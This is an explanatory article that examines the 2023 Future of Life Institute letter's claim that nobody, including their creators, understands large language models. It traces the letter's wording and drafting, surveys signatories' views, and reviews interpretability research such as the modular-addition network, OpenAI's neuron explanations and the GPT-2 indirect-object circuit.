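# The claim that "not even their creators" understand large language models in 2023 public statements

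## What the letter said, who wrote it and what kind of system it described

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text and usually train further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. During 2023, some scientists, company leaders and reporters said that nobody understood such systems, including the people who built them. The best-known version appears in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. One reason it gave was that the laboratories were racing to build ever stronger systems that "no one – not even their creators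 – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

Whether the claim is true depends largely on how it is interpreted. A company may know how it built a model and what text it used without knowing why the model gives a particular answer. It may also know a great deal and refuse to publish what it knows. People who repeated or attacked the claim did not always distinguish between these situations.

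### The wording

The clause has three verbs and one subject, "no one", which covers everybody. The aside "not even their creators" singles out the people with the best access to the systems. It also distinguishes this ignorance from the kind that secrecy causes. If a company keeps a fact about its model secret, somebody at the company knows it, so a complaint about secrecy would have to be that no one *except* the creators can understand these systems.

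The three verbs share one negation, and "or" under a negation works like "and". Write U(x), P(x) and C(x) for "person x can understand these systems", "can predict them" and "can reliably control them". The clause then amounts to this:

For every person x: not U(x), and not P(x), and not C(x).

So it contains three claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true. A developer who could forecast a model's behaviour but not explain it would refute the claim about prediction but not the one about understanding.

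"Reliably" modifies only "control", so the sentence could be true even if a company keeps its model in check most of the time. The institute did not qualify or define "understand" or "predict". The claim is easy to defend if "understand" means understand completely, but it would then also be true of many things that people build and use without much worry. If it means understand at all, one modest finding about how a model works would refute the claim. None of the letter's five notes supports this sentence, though two cite research on AI risk and on GPT-4's abilities.

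It is also not quite clear which systems the institute meant. The words "recent months", "deploy" and "can" point to models already in use. But the pause concerned only later, more powerful ones, as the Montreal computer scientist Bengio stressed in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* when explaining why he had signed. The body of the letter uses the terms "AI systems", "nonhuman minds" and "machines", but never "language model". Still, GPT-4 is the only system it names, so the natural reading is that it meant large language models.

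In a later passage, the institute described the pause as a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". An emergent capability is a skill that smaller models lack and that appears in a larger one without anyone having predicted it. "Unpredictable" may therefore refer to what the next model will be able to do, rather than to how the present model will answer a given question.

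"Black box" also has two senses. In one, an observer cannot see inside the system, as when a company keeps a model on its own servers and customers can only send and receive text. In the other, an observer can see everything inside but still cannot work out how the system produces its result.

The letter does not make clear which sense of "understand" applies, but Stuart Russell, one of the scientists the institute consulted, later made his own meaning clear. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) told senators that trained networks are black boxes "not because we cannot examine their internals" but because those internals are "largely impossible to understand". In other words, even someone who has all the training data and all the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, cannot say how it arrives at its outputs. Russell also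 called large language models opaque "in the sense that their internal principles of operation are unknown". This is about the closest thing to a definition of "understand" from anyone close to the drafting, but he gave it in July, four months after the letter, so it is only indirect evidence of what the drafters meant in March.

In the other passage, the institute said it wanted developers to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". It listed "interpretable" and "transparent" separately. Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts. Transparency, in its most common policy use, means how much a company discloses. Publishing GPT-4's size, data and weights would have made the model more transparent and let outside researchers start studying it, but would not in itself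 have made it more interpretable.

The list of eight adjectives is weak evidence that people around the letter had two concerns, because "safe" and "trustworthy" also overlap, and some researchers call a model "transparent" when they can follow its working. Bengio's post is firmer evidence. He wrote that society must take time to "better understand these systems", and in a separate passage he worried that commercial competition would lead companies to abandon the "good habits of transparency and open science" of the previous decade.

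Bengio's post also contains a sentence similar to the disputed one. He wrote that "no one, not even the leading AI experts" can be absolutely certain that people will be unable to use such tools in catastrophic ways. This is a much weaker claim, because an engineer might understand a model very well and still not be absolutely certain what strangers will do with it.

### Drafting and publication

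Two days after the letter became news, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts "such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several nonprofits that work on AI. The other signatories "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". Their signing therefore suggests that they found the text acceptable, but it is rather poor evidence that they would have chosen its wording.

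On the same page, the institute suggested that "more powerful than GPT-4" might refer to the amount of computation in a training run, but it did not explain what "understand" means. Where it returned to the subject, it wrote of "unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable AI systems", adding the word "potentially" and leaving out any mention of understanding.

Some signatories did build AI systems professionally. The institute's list of prominent names includes four such people, none of whom made GPT-4: three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, one of whom co-founded the institute, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

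According to *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023), OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March. The letter is dated 22 March, but the press coverage dates from Wednesday 29 March. *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the petition as "published Wednesday", and Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories that day. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he co-signed, although he had advised on the draft.

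A press embargo accounts for most of the gap between the two dates. The institute probably dated the finished text 22 March and released it to the public on 29 March. The institute acknowledged in its FAQ that the embargoed letter had reached social media too early and that some people had maliciously added false names. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates topped the list of signatories before the embargo lifted. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake. If Altman's had been real, the head of the company that made GPT-4 would have endorsed the words "not even their creators".

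The institute had gathered its first signatures privately. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, an interview study by two MIT students, write that it approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures "weeks before the letter was published". If those people saw the final text, it can't have been many weeks before, because the notes cite OpenAI's recent technical report on GPT-4. Asked on The New Yorker Radio Hour how the letter came about, Bengio pointed to the "unexpected and rapid rise" in the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. He and most of his colleagues had expected that level of competence to take perhaps ten or twenty years.

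Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, said six months later that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main goal was to make people "feel safe having the conversation" about slowing down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). The sentence about creators was thus written for a campaign, and its drafters had reason to prefer a short, memorable line to one that listed the exceptions.

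### How far the signatories agreed

The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its page later showed 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 for the same spring, which may include names the institute had not yet checked. A signature covered the whole letter, but the early signatories disagreed with a surprising amount of it.

Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg,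 weighed up the letter and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

Interviewees agreed more on the narrower question of understanding. Camilo Rojas of the MIT Media Lab said that the leading models "are so uninterpretable, we have often no idea what they're doing", and Struckman and Kupiec report that many interviewees said much the same. Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist at Örebro University, spoke of systems "beyond the level of complexity that we can understand and control". Arvind Tiwary, another signatory, complained that engineers build them by trial and error with "no theory".

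Several of these remarks are milder than the letter. Rojas said "often". Struckman and Kupiec, summing up, wrote that no one "entirely understands" how the models make decisions, which leaves room for considerable partial understanding. They also mix the two senses of "black box" when they write that developers "can only see the inputs and outputs". That is true of a customer, but a developer can read every one of the model's weights and still lack an explanation. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted regulation to create a "capability to scrutinize the dataset and the mechanism to train" new models. A company could grant much of that just by opening its files.

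The study cannot show how many signatories accepted the sentence as written, because none of the questions on its forms were about what developers understand. Its sample also leaves out everyone who declined to sign, as Struckman and Kupiec say. The study does make it likely that unease about uninterpretable models was common among the early signatories, including some who cared little for the rest of the letter.

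### How developers make a language model

Russell's testimony includes a plain account of the technology for senators, and it is enough to follow the dispute. A language model describes how likely any given sequence of words is. "Happy birthday" is common and "happy under" is rare. The Russian mathematician Andrey Markov began the study of such models in 1913. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-word probabilities, each of which depends on the words before:

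P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The simplest models count pairs of words in a body of text and generate output that barely resembles English. A model that uses the three preceding words produces fairly grammatical sentences that wander from topic to topic. ChatGPT 3.5 used about 3,000 preceding words, according to Russell, and could write coherent arguments and working computer programs. No one could count how often each run of 3,000 words occurs, because almost every such run is unique, so a neural network estimates the probabilities of the next word instead.

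Engineers first design the architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, what arithmetic each layer performs and how information from earlier words reaches later ones. They also collect the training data. The weights start at arbitrary values, so the network's predictions are worthless at first. Training then runs automatically. The network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next. A common measure of its error is −ln p, which is large when p is small. If the network gives "birthday" a probability of 0.2 after "Happy", the error is about 1.6; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The training program calculates which direction to nudge each weight to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this over all the data. The randomness lies mostly in which piece of text is used next, although Russell called the adjustments random. He gave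 ChatGPT's size as 175 billion weights, which he called parameters, and its training text as several hundred billion words. OpenAI did not publish the corresponding figures for GPT-4.

The resulting model can continue texts but does not yet behave like an assistant. Russell described two further phases of training for that purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the network on many thousands of conversations in which one paid participant asks questions and another plays a polite and helpful machine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, thousands of people rank the model's possible answers for accuracy, politeness and avoidance of improper subjects. A program derives a measure of quality from their rankings, and further training adjusts the weights to make answers that score well more likely. Russell told the senators that this makes racist remarks and dangerous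 advice less frequent but does not eliminate them.

Russell could describe all of these steps, but he could not tell the senators whether ChatGPT uses any coherent internal picture of the world when it answers a question. He thought its fabrications and contradictions were evidence that it does not, though he called that evidence anecdotal, "as we do not understand how ChatGPT operates internally".

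## What the creators designed and what training produced

Russell could describe every step in making ChatGPT but not how it arrives at an answer. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, made a similar point in an interview for the American television programme *60 Minutes* that CBS first broadcast on 8 October 2023. He said that researchers understand the workings of a very complicated network no better than those of a human brain. Scott Pelley, the programme's correspondent, asked how that could be, since "It was designed by people."

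In the transcript of CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton denied that people had designed the AI itself. He said they had designed the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". When the algorithm runs on data, he said, it produces complex networks that perform well, but "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things."

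Hinton was more careful here than the Future of Life Institute had been in March. He said "exactly", and a moment earlier had granted that researchers have "a very good idea of sort of roughly what it's doing". Pelley's objection rests on the ordinary assumption that the designers of a machine choose its parts for reasons and can therefore say what each part does. That is true of a bridge and of much of what goes into a neural network, but not of the weights.

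### What people write down

The part that people write is short. *microgpt*, by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, presents a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model of the GPT type. It contains a set of documents, a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, code that calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error, a network design similar to OpenAI's older GPT-2, a rule for adjusting the weights, and two loops, one for training and one for generating text. "Everything else is just efficiency", Karpathy writes. This leaves out a lot of hard engineering, as well as the later training on conversations and human rankings that Russell described. But the 200 lines contain no rules of grammar and no instructions for telling a story.

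Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made the same point about image recognition in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, four years before the letter. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording say they understand those lines, as do the students they teach. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. The researchers have all of these weights and every elementary operation, but they could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog, and they write that "neither we, nor anyone we know" has a grasp of how the processing works.

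Developers write the *learning procedure*, which is the program that adjusts a network's weights. Running it produces the *learned algorithm*, the method the finished network uses to turn an input into an output. Nobody writes this algorithm, and it exists only as a pattern in the network's fixed weights. An engineer can give a reason for the number of layers in a network but not for the value of any single weight, because nobody chose that value.

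Some researchers compare training a model to farming. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares the developer to someone who has planted, watered and weeded a tomato but still has no idea how the plant works.

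### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Hinton's comparison is right on the main point. Natural selection is a simple principle, but nobody could work out the anatomy of an eye from it. Similarly, people who write a training rule that nudges each weight to reduce the error can infer very little from it about what the weights will end up doing. In both cases a simple process runs for a long time on complicated material, and understanding how the result works requires studying the result itself.

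The evolution analogy understates how much people decide. Someone who had designed only the principle of evolution would not have chosen the climate, the predators or the food supply, but developers choose the architecture, the training text and the objective, and they pay people to rank answers so that the model becomes more polite. Plant breeding is probably a better match, since a breeder selects for a trait without knowing how the plant's cells produce it. A commenter on the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* made the same comparison, and one to pharmaceutical drugs, and thought that telling the public "we have no idea" how such things work was "at least a little bit misleading".

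Training also works differently from evolution. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and selection removes the failures, whereas training moves each weight in a calculated direction. CBS's narration, in which the machine learns "by trial and error", describes evolution better than it describes training a language model on text.

The biggest difference is that developers can read every weight in a finished network and record what every component does in response to a given prompt. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron. Developers can also change a weight and see what happens, or repeat the whole training run with one setting altered, whereas biologists cannot rerun evolution. For these reasons, Lillicrap and Kording have no doubt that a trained image network is far easier to understand than a human brain. Hinton's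 remark about brains therefore applies at most to how much researchers had found out, not to how much they could observe.

All that access still does not provide an explanation. The reason is easier to see in a network so small that researchers managed to explain it.

### A small network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind GPT-4 and related models. Its published dimensions imply a little over 200,000 weights, compared with the 175 billion that Russell gave for ChatGPT.

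The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with the right answers, and kept the rest for testing. They had written the code, could read every weight, and knew the rule behind every correct answer. Nobody knows such a rule for a language model's training text. But they still did not know how the network got its answers, and finding out took what they call "significant amounts of manual effort".

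Nanda and colleagues found a clue in the network's first step, which looks up a list of 128 numbers for each input from 0 to 112. They applied a Fourier transform to this table, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies. If the codes had been arbitrary, the table would have contained a bit of every frequency, but it contained only six. The rest of the network made real use of only five of them, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full cycles across the 113 inputs.

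From this the researchers worked out the method. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a wave with k cycles, let w = 2πk/113. The lookup table supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and the middle of the network combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

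The last step gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For these waves, that happens only when c equals a + b on the clock, so the right answer gets the top score.

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 should give 2, and each hour is 30 degrees. The angle for 9 is 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The angle for 5 is 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give 0.5 for the cosine of the sum and 0.87 for its sine, which are the values for 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The candidate answer 2 then scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 apart from rounding. The answer 3 scores 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock from 2, scores −1.

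On a 113-hour clock, a single wave gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, so the network adds up several waves. The table shows the scores for 100 + 20 if all five waves count equally. The right answer is 7, so 15 and 23 are wrong.

| Cycles (k) | Score for 7 | Score for 15 | Score for 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
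| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

On the 14-cycle wave alone, 15 scores only 0.002 below the right answer, 7. The 35-cycle wave nearly rules out 15. It does little to rule out 23, but the 52-cycle wave counts against that answer. Every wave has its highest value at 7, and no wrong answer has a higher total than 23. In the trained network, the 42-cycle and 52-cycle waves have about 1.5 times the weight of the others, but 7 still has the highest total.

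### How the researchers tested the explanation

Finding a pattern such as a wave in a network does not prove that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of someone who throws block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond uses the word. To show that a pattern matters, a researcher has to alter it and see whether the output changes.

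Nanda and colleagues did both kinds of work. In the descriptive work, they found that a weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores over all inputs and answers. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer closely followed a simple formula using the sines and cosines of one frequency.

The researchers then replaced the output of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas. The network's error on the test pairs rose by only 3 percent, from an extremely low level, with no loss of accuracy. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the error sharply. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, and deleting all the others at once reduced the error by 70 percent. When the researchers removed everything in the middle layer that feeds the five waves, the error rose to 5.27, which is worse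 than the score of about 4.73 for pure guessing among 113 answers.

This is strong evidence because the explanation correctly predicted which deletions would ruin the network and which would do nothing. An explanation that was merely plausible could easily have failed that test. The explanation is still an approximation, since 79 neurons did not fit a formula as well and the researchers left them as they were.

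The researchers also repeated the training four times with different random seeds, which changes the starting weights. Each network learned the rotation method, but with three or four frequencies instead of five, and with different ones. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31. So even someone who knew the code thoroughly could not have predicted which frequencies a network would use. But the developers' choice to use weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, mattered a great deal. Without it or something similar, the networks never learned to add pairs they had not seen.

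Other settings can change the method itself. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later experiments, which found that different training settings led networks to add in qualitatively different ways. Developers therefore have some influence over the learned algorithm, but they often don't know in advance what effect a setting will have.

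Multiplication was harder to explain. Small transformers learn to multiply modulo a prime number about as readily as they learn to add, but their method remained poorly understood for years, even though researchers could inspect the weights, because the same Fourier analysis showed a confusing mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the confusion to the researchers' choice of tool. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7.) When the analysis sorted the numbers by exponent instead of size, it showed a few clean frequencies and revealed that the network was adding exponents.

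### The objection that it is all known arithmetic

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) think it is wrong to call these systems mysterious. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they argue that we know the mechanism "because we designed and built them", and that we also know what the systems are for and which mathematical function they are meant to approximate. They don't think this is undermined when a network does things its makers can't predict, since pendulums and databases also behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, and experts understand those perfectly well. They suspect that "understanding" is not a technical term in this debate, and that people use the word to make a product seem mysterious and so sell it.

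Much of this is correct. A language model is a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, and a person could in principle do each one with pencil and paper. Developers can inspect every step. Anyone who takes "not even their creators can understand" to mean that there is an unknown force inside the machine has been misled.

But the list from Guest and colleagues leaves out the values of the weights, and the adding network's method depended on them. At about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised its training pairs, so it answered those correctly and did badly on the others. By about 14,000 passes, it was adding by rotation and got nearly everything right. Only the values of the weights changed between those points. Everything on the list stayed the same, including the network's architecture, its arithmetic operations, its purpose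 and the function the researchers wanted it to compute.

A test on new pairs would have shown that the network could now add, but not how, and it would have shown this late. Nanda and colleagues looked inside the network and found that the rotation method was largely in place by about 9,400 passes, while the network was still failing on new pairs. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. For most of that time, someone who knew only the operations and the test scores would have believed that the network was merely recalling its training data.

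Knowing the operations is therefore different from knowing the algorithm they carry out. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating a phrase like "matrix multiplication" as if it explained what a model is doing. They grant that one could write down a whole language model as a single enormous formula, but such a formula would be useless for explaining why the model behaved as it did in a particular case. Similarly, Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, considers the claim that the models are "just statistics" correct but misleading. He compares it to saying that rivers are just water, which tells him almost nothing about any given river.

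The comparison with pendulums fails for a related reason. A short equation describes all of a pendulum's motion, even when that motion is too chaotic to predict. For a trained network, the only complete description available at the start is the full list of weights. Sometimes a shorter one exists, as it did for addition, but someone has to find and check it.

A short description may not always exist, and addition may give too hopeful an impression. Mathematicians knew the identities for sines and cosines long before anyone trained a network, so there was a neat rule to find. Lillicrap and Kording contrast noughts and crosses, where three rules are enough never to lose, with Go, where nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing well. They argue that much of what a capable network stores consists of particular facts about the world that no principle could generate, such as that balloons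 are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. If they are right, a full account of a large language model's method might be nearly as long as the model. Researchers could still explain parts of it, and Gyges mentions evidence that language models do some addition by rotation.

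## What "understand" meant, and how much understanding there was

Someone who can explain parts of a trained network but not the whole could reasonably say that they understand it or that they don't. Machine-learning researchers had already run into this problem with the word "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called some models interpretable and others not, without defining the word. He found that it covered several distinct ideas, and he wanted anyone making such a claim to fix a definition first. The Future of Life Institute did not define "understand" in its 2023 letter, but Lipton's definitions suit its sentence fairly well.

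### Four things the word can mean

Lipton's strictest test, which he calls *simulatability*, is whether a person can take in the whole model at once. Given the input and the weights, they should be able to work through every calculation and reach the output in a reasonable time. Passing depends more on the model's size than on its type, so a compact neural network may pass more easily than a very deep decision tree.

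A large language model fails this test by a huge margin. Russell gave ChatGPT's size as 175 billion weights, and a model that size does roughly one multiplication per weight for each piece of text it generates. Someone doing one multiplication per second without a break would need about 5,500 years to produce a single word, and would still not know why the model produced that word.

*Decomposability* means that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A branch in a medical decision tree, for instance, might stand for all patients whose blood pressure exceeds some limit. In 2023, researchers could give such explanations for only a small share of a language model's parts. Lipton warns that such explanations can mislead even in simple models. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age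 and weak immune systems.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood why training works so well for deep networks, or could guarantee that it would work on a new problem. By 2023 developers knew much more, though from experience rather than proof. They could forecast a large model's average error, but not which method it would learn.

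Some later authors use the same term for a much weaker condition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Any language model with downloadable weights meets that condition. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about such a model and still disagree about whether it is transparent. This seems to explain much of the disagreement between Guest and colleagues and the people they criticise.

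The remaining sense is the ability to say why a given output occurred. Lipton illustrates why this matters with a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave those with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Someone who knew the reason for the predictions would have seen this problem, which would not have shown up in accuracy scores.

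It is easy to give reasons for a model's output but hard to check them. Lipton puts explanations given after the fact, such as a written justification or a list of similar cases, in a separate category because they can be useful without showing how the model works. People explain their own decisions this way, and Lipton points out that they have none of his three kinds of transparency. But an explanation tuned to satisfy an audience may be plausible and wrong. A stricter explanation identifies something inside the model that produced the output, so that changing it would change the output. Most people probably have this kind in mind when they hear that a machine's creators don't understand it, and in 2023 it was mostly missing.

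### Bowman's more careful claim

Samuel Bowman published *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, in April 2023, within weeks of the letter. Bowman, a researcher at New York University and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected evidence from earlier work for eight points that he expected to surprise outsiders. He believed that the researchers who develop the models, mostly in private laboratories, shared these views reasonably widely, so the survey is fairly good evidence of what the "creators" themselves thought.

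His fifth point is that experts cannot yet interpret the inner workings of large language models. He wrote that, as of early 2023, no technique could "lay out in any satisfactory way" the knowledge, reasoning or goals that a model uses when it produces an output.

Bowman's statement is narrower than the institute's. He dated it and wrote about the available techniques rather than about what anyone "can" understand. The word "satisfactory" allows for partial success, and he acknowledged that researchers had some coarse tools for testing whether a model represents particular kinds of information.

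He reported several results from such tools. Language models' internal representations of colour words closely match facts about human colour perception. Models trained only on lists of moves in a board game, with no access to the board, develop an internal record of its state at each turn. These findings are compatible with his fifth point, because the fact that a model tracks the board does not explain how it arrives at its next move.

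Bowman's main reason was size. A model has hundreds of billions of connections, and it uses some of them many times while processing a single text, so he considered any precise explanation "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". This argument is too strong. Size does rule out stepping through the whole computation, and it makes a short description harder to find and perhaps less likely to exist, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. The adding network had over 200,000 weights, and a few lines of trigonometry described what they did.

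Bowman also pointed to experience, since researchers had often found that a technique which seemed to give insight into a language model was severely misleading. A chatbot such as ChatGPT will readily give reasons for its answer, but Bowman noted that these do not reliably match the process that produced it. They are the kind of explanation Lipton warned about.

The survey also covers the letter's other two verbs, "predict" and "control". Bowman wrote that overall capability improves predictably with investment but specific skills do not, and that there is no reliable way to steer the models. His remaining points are that models can outperform people on tasks they learned from people, that they need not share the values of their creators or of text on the web, and that short conversations with them are often misleading.

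### OpenAI's score for every neuron

A month after Bowman's survey, OpenAI published an attempt to measure how many parts of a language model anyone could explain. It introduced the work with an admission that "our understanding of how they work internally is still very limited". Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. A neuron in such a model is a small unit that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text. The largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 of them, and the researchers used GPT-4 to do the same three things for each one:

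1. *Explain.* GPT-4 received some passages of text together with the neuron's activation on each word. It wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to.
2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 then received the description without the real activations, and predicted how strongly a neuron of that kind would respond to each word of a text.
3. *Score.* A program compared the predictions with the real activations. The score was essentially a correlation, so 1 meant a perfect match and a value near 0 meant that the description was useless.

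Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "Paris is larger than Lyon" are 9, 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the description is "capital cities", the simulated activations might be 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.67. If it is "cities", they might be 10, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which gives a correlation of more than 0.99. The method therefore gives a higher score to a description that is neither too narrow nor too broad, at least on the passages tested.

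According to OpenAI, just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and the researchers noticed many interesting ones that GPT-4 failed to explain. The technique also worked less well on larger models.

The other 99.7 percent were not necessarily beyond understanding. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short phrase could have described them. The count also depends on the threshold. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalled that by the team's most generous measure about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable, which is still only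 about 5,000 out of 307,200.

Even a high score shows only that researchers can say what text activates a neuron, not how the rest of the network uses the activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences. The explanations also leave out the mechanism that activates the neuron, so they could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

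*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked some of the results that September. It tested whether a neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron's activation affected how the model handled the concept described. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts. A third of one percent therefore probably overstates the share of neurons the researchers had really explained.

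### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

By then, the best evidence that researchers understood *something* about a real language model was already six months old. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, with about 120 million weights. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John have gone to the store and the text ends at "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences.

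The researchers wanted to know which components led the model to favour the right name. They concentrated on attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The model gives each name a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. To measure success, the researchers subtracted the wrong name's score from the right one's. The average gap was 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary".

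They then worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced each head's output, one at a time, with what that head had produced for a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap between the two scores fell sharply, that head mattered. They next looked for the earlier heads that influenced it, and so on towards the input.

The process runs roughly as follows. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before and pass on its earlier position. At the end of the sentence, four other heads use this information to reduce the weight that the final group of heads gives to "John". The final heads copy the name with the most weight, which is now "Mary". The model thus finds the names, excludes the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

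Wang and colleagues tested the individual steps of their explanation as well as the whole. When they disrupted the four heads that suppress "John", the final heads gave more weight to "John" and less to "Mary". They also checked that the final heads copy names. In more than 95 percent of trials, the name that went into one of these heads was among its five strongest outputs, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

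The full circuit, as researchers call such a set of cooperating components, has 26 heads of seven kinds. Each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes just 1.1 percent of all combinations of a head and a position. The researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with average values, which removed information about the particular names. The gap between the scores, which measures the model's performance, was still 87 percent of its original size.

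If the explanation is right and the model excludes names that occur twice, it should also have trouble when both names do. The researchers inserted a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Repeating the wrong name in the same place had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit, but the prediction could still have failed.

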